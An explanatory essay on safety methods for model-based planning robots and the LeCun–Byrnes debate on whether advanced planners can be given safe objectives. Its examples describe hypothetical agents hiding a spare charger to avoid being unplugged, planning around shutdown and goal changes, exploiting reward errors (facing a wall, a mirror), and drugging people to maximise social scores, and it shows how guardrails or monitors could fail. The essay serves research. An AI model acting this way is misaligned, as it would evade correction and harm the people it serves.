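Designers sometimes use model uncertainty as a warning of danger, although an unfamiliar situation may be safe and a familiar one dangerous. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, a paper for a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference, tested this on a simulated robot. The robot crosses a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it detects with a laser scanner. At each step, the planner compares 50 action sequences of ten steps and picks the one with the lowest cost:

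cost = predicted distance to the goal + small cost for movement + λ × risk

Wang kept the dynamics model and the planner the same and changed only the measure of risk. The table shows how many of 200 runs ended in a collision.

| Measure of risk | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Network trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
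| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The collision network was small and was trained on about 50,000 recorded steps, each labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision. It cut collisions by almost half. The uncertainty penalty seemed to increase them, but each percentage has a margin of error of several points. Wang reports a significance test only for the difference between the uncertainty penalty and the collision network.

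Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. Near moving obstacles it was slightly negative (−0.06), because the model could predict an obstacle's movement well once the robot had detected it. Uncertainty was higher in open areas with little data, so the penalty pushed the robot out of them and into narrow gaps.

However, without a risk term, the planner's cost did not include collisions. The collision network and the distance measure added them, but the uncertainty penalty could not. MOPO's penalty is meant instead to keep dynamics errors from inflating the predicted return. Wang also limits the claim to settings where the robot can't see everything and a small change in position can mean a crash. In fully visible environments with smooth dynamics, uncertainty penalties produce more sensible behavior.

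A more accurate dynamics model didn't help Wang's robot either. Training one model on 16 times as much data cut its prediction error by a factor of 3.4, but the robot's reward barely changed. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of another world model on a navigation task, and the version with the lowest one-step error was the worst for long-range planning.

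A network that learns to predict collisions needs examples of them in its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) gives the example of a robot playing Jenga, where most of the ways the tower can fall never appear in that data. A collision network may rate such a fall as safe, while an uncertainty penalty might flag it as unfamiliar. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a planner that combines the two signals, penalising both predicted safety violations and model uncertainty.

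### Planning for the worst plausible reward

When the reward itself is uncertain, the designer can give the robot a set of plausible reward functions and have it choose the policy whose lowest value under any of them is highest:

max over π of [min over R of J_R(π)]

J_R(π) is the value of policy π under reward R. The cautious robots in the inverse reward design experiments avoided lava by planning in a similar way.

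Suppose the robot finds small pieces of cardboard on the floor. They may be rubbish or part of a puzzle.

| Plan | Value if rubbish | Value if puzzle | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep everything | 10 | −50 | −50 |
| Sweep around the pieces | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Stay on the charger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot is 99% sure that the pieces are rubbish, sweeping everything has the highest average value (9.4 against 8), but a worst-case planner sweeps around them.

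Like using several reward models, this doesn't help against an error that every reward in the set shares, and a very large set may make the robot too cautious to leave its charger.

The result also depends on the zero point of each reward function. Subtracting 100 from every value in the "rubbish" column doesn't change which plan is best if the pieces are rubbish. But the worst cases become −90, −92 and −100, so the robot sweeps everything, including a possible puzzle. Comparisons of equally long clips don't reveal this constant, so the designer has to set it another way, such as by giving the charger a value of zero under every reward.

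### Staying close to trusted behaviour

The designer may not know how the reward could be wrong, but may have a policy π₀ that has worked safely so far. A common method subtracts a penalty for moving away from it:

average predicted reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the trusted ones. If the robot chooses among whole plans, the best solution multiplies each plan's trusted probability by exp(R̂/β), where R̂ is the plan's predicted reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

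Suppose the trusted policy picks at random from 1,000 plans. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but wrongly gives 100 to the last plan, which parks the robot in front of a mirror. With a penalty strength of β = 10, the robot chooses the mirror about 96% of the time. With β = 20, it does so about 13% of the time, but its other choices average only 0.05 points better than random picks from the 999 correctly scored plans. One huge error can therefore still determine most of the robot's choices unless the penalty is strong enough to prevent almost all improvement.

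*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, handles this case better. The robot ranks the trusted policy's plans by predicted reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 10%, it picks from the 100 highest-ranked plans, so it chooses the mirror only 1% of the time. The other 99 are on average about 1.75 points better than a typical plan.

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. The expected harm can therefore rise by at most a factor of 1/q, here 10, whatever the harm is and whether it comes from a wrong reward or wrong dynamics. But the factor applies to each choice, so if the robot quantilises ten successive actions separately instead of choosing one whole plan, the limit rises to 10¹⁰. The method also needs a trusted policy that rarely does harm but sometimes does well. If the trusted policy never uses the mop,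 the robot won't use it either.

### Optimising something else

None of these methods gives the robot the intended objective. A worst-case planner maximises the value it can guarantee, and a robot with a KL penalty is partly rewarded for acting as it did before. By design, a quantiliser does not always choose the plan it ranks highest. If the original reward was right, these methods give the owner a worse plan.

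A planner can also exploit the added term. MOPO's penalty was meant to keep the robot away from unreliable predictions, but the robot can also raise its score by making the house more predictable. Suppose the dynamics model predicts the cat poorly, so that u is 0.05 higher whenever the cat is in the kitchen. With λ = 9, the robot gains 0.45 points per step by shutting the cat in a cupboard.

A robot doesn't have to pursue the exact objective to be useful, though. Most owners would accept a slightly dirtier floor for a much lower risk of fire. The protection depends on settings such as β and q, and a designer who wants better performance will be tempted to lower them.

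### Correcting the dynamics with human judgements

ReQueST uses people's judgements of imagined behaviour to train the reward model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses such judgements to repair the dynamics model instead. People choose which of two imagined clips is more realistic, not which shows better task performance. In the paper's example, a mistaken model lets an agent pass through a wall and reach the goal of a maze in three steps instead of seven. Somebody judging realism will reject this shortcut, whereas somebody judging task performance may prefer it and so reinforce the error.

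The method reuses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces a clip's total reward with the logarithm of the probability that the dynamics model gives it:

ℓ = Σ ln T̂(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The experiments use clips of a single step, so the predicted chance that people prefer clip A is the probability of A divided by the sum of the two clips' probabilities. If the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to passing through the wall and 0.1 to bumping into it, it predicts that people will find passing through more realistic two times out of three. When people choose the bump, training makes it more likely relative to passing through.

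RENEW chooses its questions where the model is most uncertain:

1. It measures how much an ensemble of three dynamics models disagrees about each starting state.
2. It picks starting states in proportion to this disagreement, chooses random actions and has the model generate several possible results.
3. A person says which result is the most plausible.
4. Training adjusts the dynamics models to fit the answers.
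5. It measures the disagreement again and repeats the process.

In one test, Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models on 500 recorded steps in mazes of different sizes and then repaired them with 1,600 answers. The table shows the percentage of steps the models predicted correctly.

| Maze | Before | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
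| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

RENEW's advantage over random questions is small in the two larger mazes, where the margins of error overlap. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 answers to random questions made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. But random questions did better than RENEW in two tasks with continuous movement when each question offered only two results to choose from.

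Comparisons carry little information about dynamics. When RENEW did not choose the questions, models that learned from comparisons alone needed about a million answers to match 1,000 recorded steps. The method therefore makes sense mainly where recordings are dangerous or expensive to make, such as recordings of a robot falling down the stairs.

In these experiments, a program that knew the true dynamics gave the answers in place of people, and it made no mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and uncertainty but did not train a policy in the repaired models, so they haven't shown that policies exploit these models less. RENEW also produces few questions about an error that all three models share, because their predictions don't differ there. It targets only obvious violations of physics, not subtler errors such as a missing smear on a greasy floor.

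### A wrong reward with plenty of data

The robot that earns full points by facing the wall may have done so thousands of times during training. In that case, its reward model has learned the specified reward correctly, and its dynamics model accurately predicts what the wall will look like.

Short rollouts don't help, because the points arrive at the next step, and a lower discount factor makes immediate points count for even more relative to later ones. MOPO's uncertainty penalty is almost zero, since the wall is one of the easiest things to predict. A worst-case planner doesn't avoid the wall if all its candidate reward functions were fitted to the same points. A quantiliser with q = 10% picks at random from the top-scoring 10% of the trusted policy's plans, so if 5% of all the policy's plans already face the wall, the quantiliser will face it half the time. People who answer RENEW's questions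 will confirm that the imagined wall looks realistic.

More data of the same kind will make the reward model more confident without correcting its errors. Correcting them requires different information, such as a complaint from the robot's owner.

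## Can a planning agent be given a safe objective?

If a cleaning robot faces the wall instead of cleaning, its owner can complain and the designer can correct the reward. Researchers disagree about whether such corrections will be enough for far more capable planning agents. Yann LeCun argues that engineers can build safety into the objective from the start. Steven Byrnes, who has spent years working on aligning this type of agent, argues that nobody knows what the objective should contain. They share many assumptions about how such an agent would work and disagree mainly about its reward.

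### LeCun's built-in costs

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The *intrinsic cost* IC measures how bad the state is now. Engineers write it by hand, and nothing may change it afterwards, because LeCun wants to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. The *trainable critic* TC predicts later intrinsic costs, so it serves as a value estimate. The agent stores the states it has seen or imagined together with their intrinsic costs. To train the critic, it takes a stored state s_τ and the cost δ steps later, and minimises

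‖IC(s_{τ+δ}) − TC(s_τ)‖²

The intrinsic cost is itself a weighted sum, and each term gives the agent one drive:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + u_kIC_k(s)

LeCun suggests that a robot's objective include terms for dangerous heat, excessive force and a low battery. He also suggests terms for curiosity, for company and praise, and for pain in nearby people. A separate module, the *configurator*, adjusts the weights of these terms to suit the task.

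The agent chooses its actions by decision-time planning. Because every module is differentiable, the planner can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total cost, and use this to improve the sequence. LeCun notes that in most reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment and is an unknown function that the agent has to probe by acting. His agent can calculate its costs for states it has only imagined. LeCun's phrase about an unknown function describes the method he wants to replace, but the forum post *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable* treats it as an admission that nobody can write the objective.

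More recently, LeCun has emphasised guardrails. Responding in August 2025 to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that researchers give AI something like a mother's instincts, he called it a simplified version of his own proposal. Under that proposal, AI systems can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails (TechSpot, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are*). His examples of guardrails include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*).

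In slides for a talk, LeCun (2024) asked for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In an interview in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he objected to fine-tuning because, however many answers experts write for a language model, there is always a long tail of questions outside the training set, where the model may produce nonsense. A planner with a guardrail can reject a plan that would hit a toddler sitting behind a door, even without an example of that particular situation, if its world model predicts the collision.

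LeCun regards prediction as a condition for safety. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he thinks almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without this ability "might be dangerous". He expects objective-driven systems to be safe by construction. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk from AI with that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation keep low.

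### How firm a guardrail would be

The 2022 formula adds the costs together, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any guardrail. Suppose each dirty tile costs the cleaning robot 1 point per step, and brushing against a child costs 50. If brushing against the child lets the robot clean 8 tiles 10 steps sooner, it will do so, because this saves 80 points. A guardrail cost of 100 would prevent this, but not if the robot could clean the tiles 15 steps sooner, which would save 120 points.

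LeCun's phrase "subject to guardrails" suggests a firmer rule, under which the planner discards every plan that breaks a guardrail, whatever the plan would gain. But in a house with a child, almost any movement the robot makes has some chance of contact with the child, so a rule that allowed no chance of contact would forbid almost all movement. The designer therefore has to choose a limit on that probability, perhaps one in a million, and the world model has to estimate such small probabilities correctly.

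A fixed cost function also doesn't govern every action in the 2022 design. Planning is slow, so LeCun has the agent train a reactive policy to copy the planner's actions. That policy then acts without using the world model or the costs. Its good behaviour depends on how well it generalises from the planner's examples, which is the weakness LeCun sees in fine-tuning. An agent could avoid this by checking every reactive move against the guardrails, but it would act more slowly.

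The other gap is the configurator, which can change the weights of the intrinsic cost's terms even though the terms themselves are immutable. If it cuts the weight on the penalty for touching a child to a tenth, the penalty falls from 50 to 5. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and doesn't specify how it would choose subgoals. Engineers could fix the weights of the guardrail terms and let the configurator change only the others.

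### Drives that favour control

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, starts with hunger, pain and curiosity, three of the ordinary drives in LeCun's design. An agent with almost any strong aim has a reason to keep operating, gather resources and stop others from changing its aims, because these help it succeed. AI safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, and Byrnes applies it to all three drives.

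Suppose the robot loses 100 points if its battery runs out. Its owner plugs it in 95% of the time when it asks, so relying on her carries an expected loss of 5 points. Hiding a spare charger where she can't unplug it takes 1 point of effort and always works. The robot therefore hides the charger, although nobody gave it a drive for independence. This incentive weakens if the robot discounts future losses heavily. If the battery would run out ten steps from now and the discount factor γ is 0.5, the expected loss from relying on the owner shrinks to about 0.005 points, and the robot doesn't hide the charger. But a robot this short-sighted also wouldn't do useful tasks with delayed rewards, such as fetching the mop.

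Curiosity works in a similar way. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun describes it as trying actions whose results the agent can't predict reliably. This reverses the sign of MOPO's uncertainty penalty, so the robot would gain by keeping the unpredictable cat in the kitchen. Byrnes worries that if a more capable agent expected people to run out of interesting things for it to investigate, it could secure its own supply without asking them.

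He thinks removing the three drives wouldn't solve the problem. Curiosity may be essential for the agent to learn at all, and useful aims such as designing a better solar cell create the same pressure. He also doesn't think treating the agent well would be enough, because people who lack any concern for others feel hunger and pain too, and treating them well doesn't make them kind.

Other terms in the objective could outweigh the drives towards control. LeCun's agent would also have social drives and a guardrail for subservience, and in the charger example an obedience cost above 4 points would be enough. The outcome then depends on whether engineers can write those terms.

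### A score for kindness

LeCun's paper describes the social drives in a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how an engineer would implement them. In his version, people watch video recorded by the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

- Is the robot interacting with people?
- Are people nearby experiencing joy?
- Is the robot in human company?
- Is somebody praising it?
- Is anybody in pain?

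Each frame's score is a weighted average of the ratings, with a negative weight on pain. The engineers train a network to predict this score, then freeze the network and put it into the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes's counterexample is an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on a drip of morphine and heroin, so that they deliriously thank it. The agent could earn full marks on the first four questions and none for pain. Byrnes argues that nothing in the proposal gives a strong reason to expect an agent not to do this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would.

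The network and the critic both have to generalise, the network from labelled video to situations that no labeller saw, and the critic from past costs to plans unlike any the agent has carried out. The network is frozen, so if it overrates a strange scene, it will keep doing so for as long as the scene lasts. Byrnes imagines, for example, an agent that edits films of happy people and finds that certain odd textures raise its score. If the critic overrates a strange plan, the intrinsic cost will reveal the mistake, but only after the agent has carried out the plan, when it may be too late.

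Both errors are worse than an ordinary failure to generalise because the agent's search favours plans that exploit them. This is also why the planner in earlier examples chose the mirror or the overrated plan. An agent that can invent new technology has many more unusual plans to choose from. Byrnes adds that a plan that exploits an error in the critic would look like a brilliant solution to such an agent.

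Byrnes accepts that the frozen network might generalise better if it took latent features as input instead of raw video, but he expects labelling to be harder. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label depends on whether the latent state represents the physical feeling or the distress, and labellers can't easily tell. One commenter proposed starting from a large model trained on video and text. Byrnes replied that he had assumed engineers would do so, and that it wasn't the hard part.

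His argument concerns only one guess at how to implement a brief sketch, so it can't show that every set of social drives would fail. He thinks it is probably possible in principle to build a kind agent with a brain-like design, since people have brains and are sometimes kind. But he doesn't treat this as proof, because people may need a human body and a childhood among other people to become kind. He also sees an advantage in designs like LeCun's. Engineers know which part of the agent predicts and which part evaluates, even if they can't interpret the numbers inside, so they can intervene on either part. If they could interpret the critic well enough, they might even correct the agent's motives directly, without a perfect intrinsic cost.

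### Leventov's changes

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Roman Leventov's reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture. One is an *Altruism Controller*, a module that records how much social and self-interested costs usually contribute to the agent's choices in each context. For example, when a robot opens a cabinet, saving power may reasonably determine how it moves its arm, but its plan for the whole day should depend more on whether people will be happy at the end of it. If self-interested costs dominate a kind of plan that social costs usually determine, the controller interrupts the agent and makes it plan again.

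Suppose social costs normally account for 70% of the chosen day plan's advantage, but one morning they account for only 10%. The controller would stop the robot, and it might well catch the hidden charger this way. But the controller relies on the same social scores. The plan with the drips would have excellent social scores, which might account for 95% of its advantage, so the controller would detect nothing wrong.

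Leventov's second change addresses this kind of error by adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan shows sound reasoning in ethics, psychology, science and other disciplines. A critic that understood happiness as people do would reject the drips. He concedes that people disagree about these disciplines, that the project would be enormous, and that a network may not be able to learn the disciplines by imitation. The controller could also fail.

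Byrnes answered that he would have no idea what code to write for these parts of the critic even if only one person's opinions counted, so disagreement among people was not his main difficulty.

In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Leventov also proposed dealing with drifting features by slowing the world model's learning. He argued that immutability is a matter of degree, so engineers could make the model learn slowly enough for the cost, the critic and human understanding to keep up. He estimated that its high-level concepts should barely change within any five-year period. This would preserve the meaning of the cost, but a robot that isn't allowed to form new concepts for five years loses much of the benefit of learning.

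### Rewards from the world

In their 2025 chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose tailoring rewards to each user. They suggest that an agent that very effectively pursued a single measurement, such as profit or energy use, might become broadly intelligent, but they accept that users need to be able to steer it towards other goals. Byrnes quotes the proposal in his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

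They therefore propose two levels of optimisation, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the network that produces the reward r_θ:

- at the lower level, the agent chooses its policy to maximise Σ γᵗr_θ(s_t, a_t);
- at the upper level, training adjusts θ to make users more satisfied with the result.

For a user who wants to learn Spanish, r_θ might return her exam results. Such measurements provide a signal at many steps, so a small amount of human feedback can guide a lot of learning. The proposal also doesn't require the designer to get the objective right in advance, as LeCun's does.

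Byrnes agrees that this works now. Engineers train an agent and watch what it does. If it does something they didn't intend, they switch it off and change the reward. He expects the method to fail once an agent can plan well in the real world, because it would then plan around being switched off. An agent rewarded for its user's heart rate and step count could force her to exercise forever and prevent her from changing its goal. It might behave well for as long as it depended on her, so demonstrations would keep improving until the agent suddenly became dangerous.

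This argument applies only to an agent that predicts the correction and judges it by its present reward. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, an agent that planned as if its present reward would guide all its later actions did not avoid the user who would correct it. Designers might build agents to plan this way, but Silver and Sutton's method makes that harder because users change the reward repeatedly. The agent's experience would contain many examples of a changed reward followed by different behaviour, and an accurate world model would learn to predict these changes.

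Byrnes also warns against judging such agents by today's chatbots. A language model learns during its initial training to imitate text written by people, so it picks up much of their ordinary decency. A reinforcement learning agent that watches somebody queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but it doesn't come to want to queue, or to care about the people in front, unless its reward makes it.

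### Whether agents pursue reward at all

In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner disputes the assumption, common in arguments like these, that a trained agent will want reward. He argues that reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it during training, and that the agent need not want it any more than a person has to want whatever shaped her habits.

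The objection has real force for a policy that learns by trial and error. A simple form of the learning rule is

change in parameters ∝ Σ G_t × ∇ ln π(a_t | s_t)

Training uses the return G_t to make the actions that the robot took more or less likely. The robot doesn't need the reward as an input, so after training the designer could delete the reward function and the robot would clean exactly as before. Training also doesn't encourage actions the robot has never tried. If it never faced the wall during training, it may never learn to do so, even though facing the wall would earn full reward.

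A decision-time planner has no basis for choosing an action without its reward model, and replacing the model may change its next action. If the new model rewards facing the wall, the planner can do so without ever having been rewarded for it, as long as it can find a plan. LeCun's claim that such agents are steerable and Byrnes's fears about them both depend on this property.

Dreamer-type agents fall in between. Their policies act without consulting the reward model, so Turner's argument applies to them. But they train in imagination, where they can try far more behaviour than in reality, so they have more chances to discover the wall.

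Part of Turner's point also holds for planners, because they maximise a prediction. Byrnes notes that a plan's score generally comes from the learned value function, which may disagree with the true reward. He gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they expect to regret it, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. An alcoholic may even take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

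With a long horizon, the critic can supply most of a plan's score, as DreamerV3's value network estimates most of the return. A learned network would then do most of the evaluation even if the intrinsic cost were perfect. This weakens the claim that an agent will seek reward for its own sake, but it doesn't make the agent's objective safer, because the designer controls the critic less directly than the cost she wrote.

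### Prediction without a goal

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 avoiding the problem by building a system with no goals of its own. Their *Scientist AI* would have a world model that produces theories to explain data, and a second part that uses the theories to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. It would keep several theories when the data fit more than one. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

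Such a system would answer the cleaning robot's owner when she asks questions like "If the robot mops now, how likely is it that the floor will be clean tonight?" It would have no battery drive and no reason to hide a charger. She wouldn't have to weight every concern in advance, because she could ask about the vases, the cat and the floorboards separately and decide for herself.

But the user now has to ask the right questions. If she asks only about visible dirt, she may choose a plan that pushes the dirt under the sofa. A guardrail needs a definition of harm and a limit on how probable that harm can be, and both are value judgments. Her questions also have to refer to the right things in the system's model, and the system's answers have to describe what will happen rather than what she would conclude from a video. The user therefore takes on the specification problem, but in smaller pieces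 that she can revise after seeing the answers.

How much this helps depends on who searches for the plan. If the owner compares three plans herself, the best-looking one will usually be only a little overrated. If she connects the system to a program that tries a million plans and carries out the one with the best answers, that plan can be overrated by much more. She has then built a planning agent whose objective is her list of questions. Owners will be tempted to do this because checking plans by hand is slow.

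### What would settle the dispute

LeCun and Byrnes both think people can in principle build advanced planning agents with good motives. LeCun treats designing the objective as an engineering task that researchers can work out along with the rest of the design. Byrnes wants researchers to solve it before they develop the rest, and in December 2025 he was still calling for a research field devoted to designing reward functions.

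The most direct evidence would come from LeCun's supporters publishing a complete cost function, including code for subservience and empathy, then freezing it and letting others attack it in a simulator with the strongest planners they can build. If the true outcomes kept improving as the planners compared more plans and got better world models, Byrnes's argument about adversarial search would be much weaker. If the outcomes improved and then collapsed, as the true reward did in some of Pan and colleagues' experiments, testing guardrails on weak planners would offer little assurance about strong ones. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* presents V-JEPA 2 as a technical example of LeCun's approach, but V-JEPA 2-AC can't settle the question because it plans towards goal images and has no social drives to test.

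The sides also disagree about whether engineers will be able to learn from their mistakes. LeCun expects people to stay in charge of AI systems that outperform them, as a professor directs able students, and his comparison with aircraft suggests that engineers can steadily improve the systems through testing. Byrnes expects the most important errors to appear only once the agent can get around attempts to correct it. Researchers could test this by giving planning agents a way to avoid correction in a simulator and measuring how often they use it as their world models improve. A low rate would be weak evidence against Byrnes's view if the agents could tell they were being tested.

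Another disagreement is about where kindness comes from. Byrnes thinks that the human brain has specific machinery for it, which nobody has yet described well enough to copy. A working description would help specify LeCun's social drives. So would an agent that learned to care about people from rewards of the kind Silver and Sutton propose, and kept caring when it gained nothing by it. Language models already provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In 2025, Byrnes saw small but growing amounts of callous behaviour in models whose abilities came partly from reinforcement learning. If he is right that reinforcement learning is the cause, such behaviour should become more common as its share of training grows, unless developers find a reward that prevents it.
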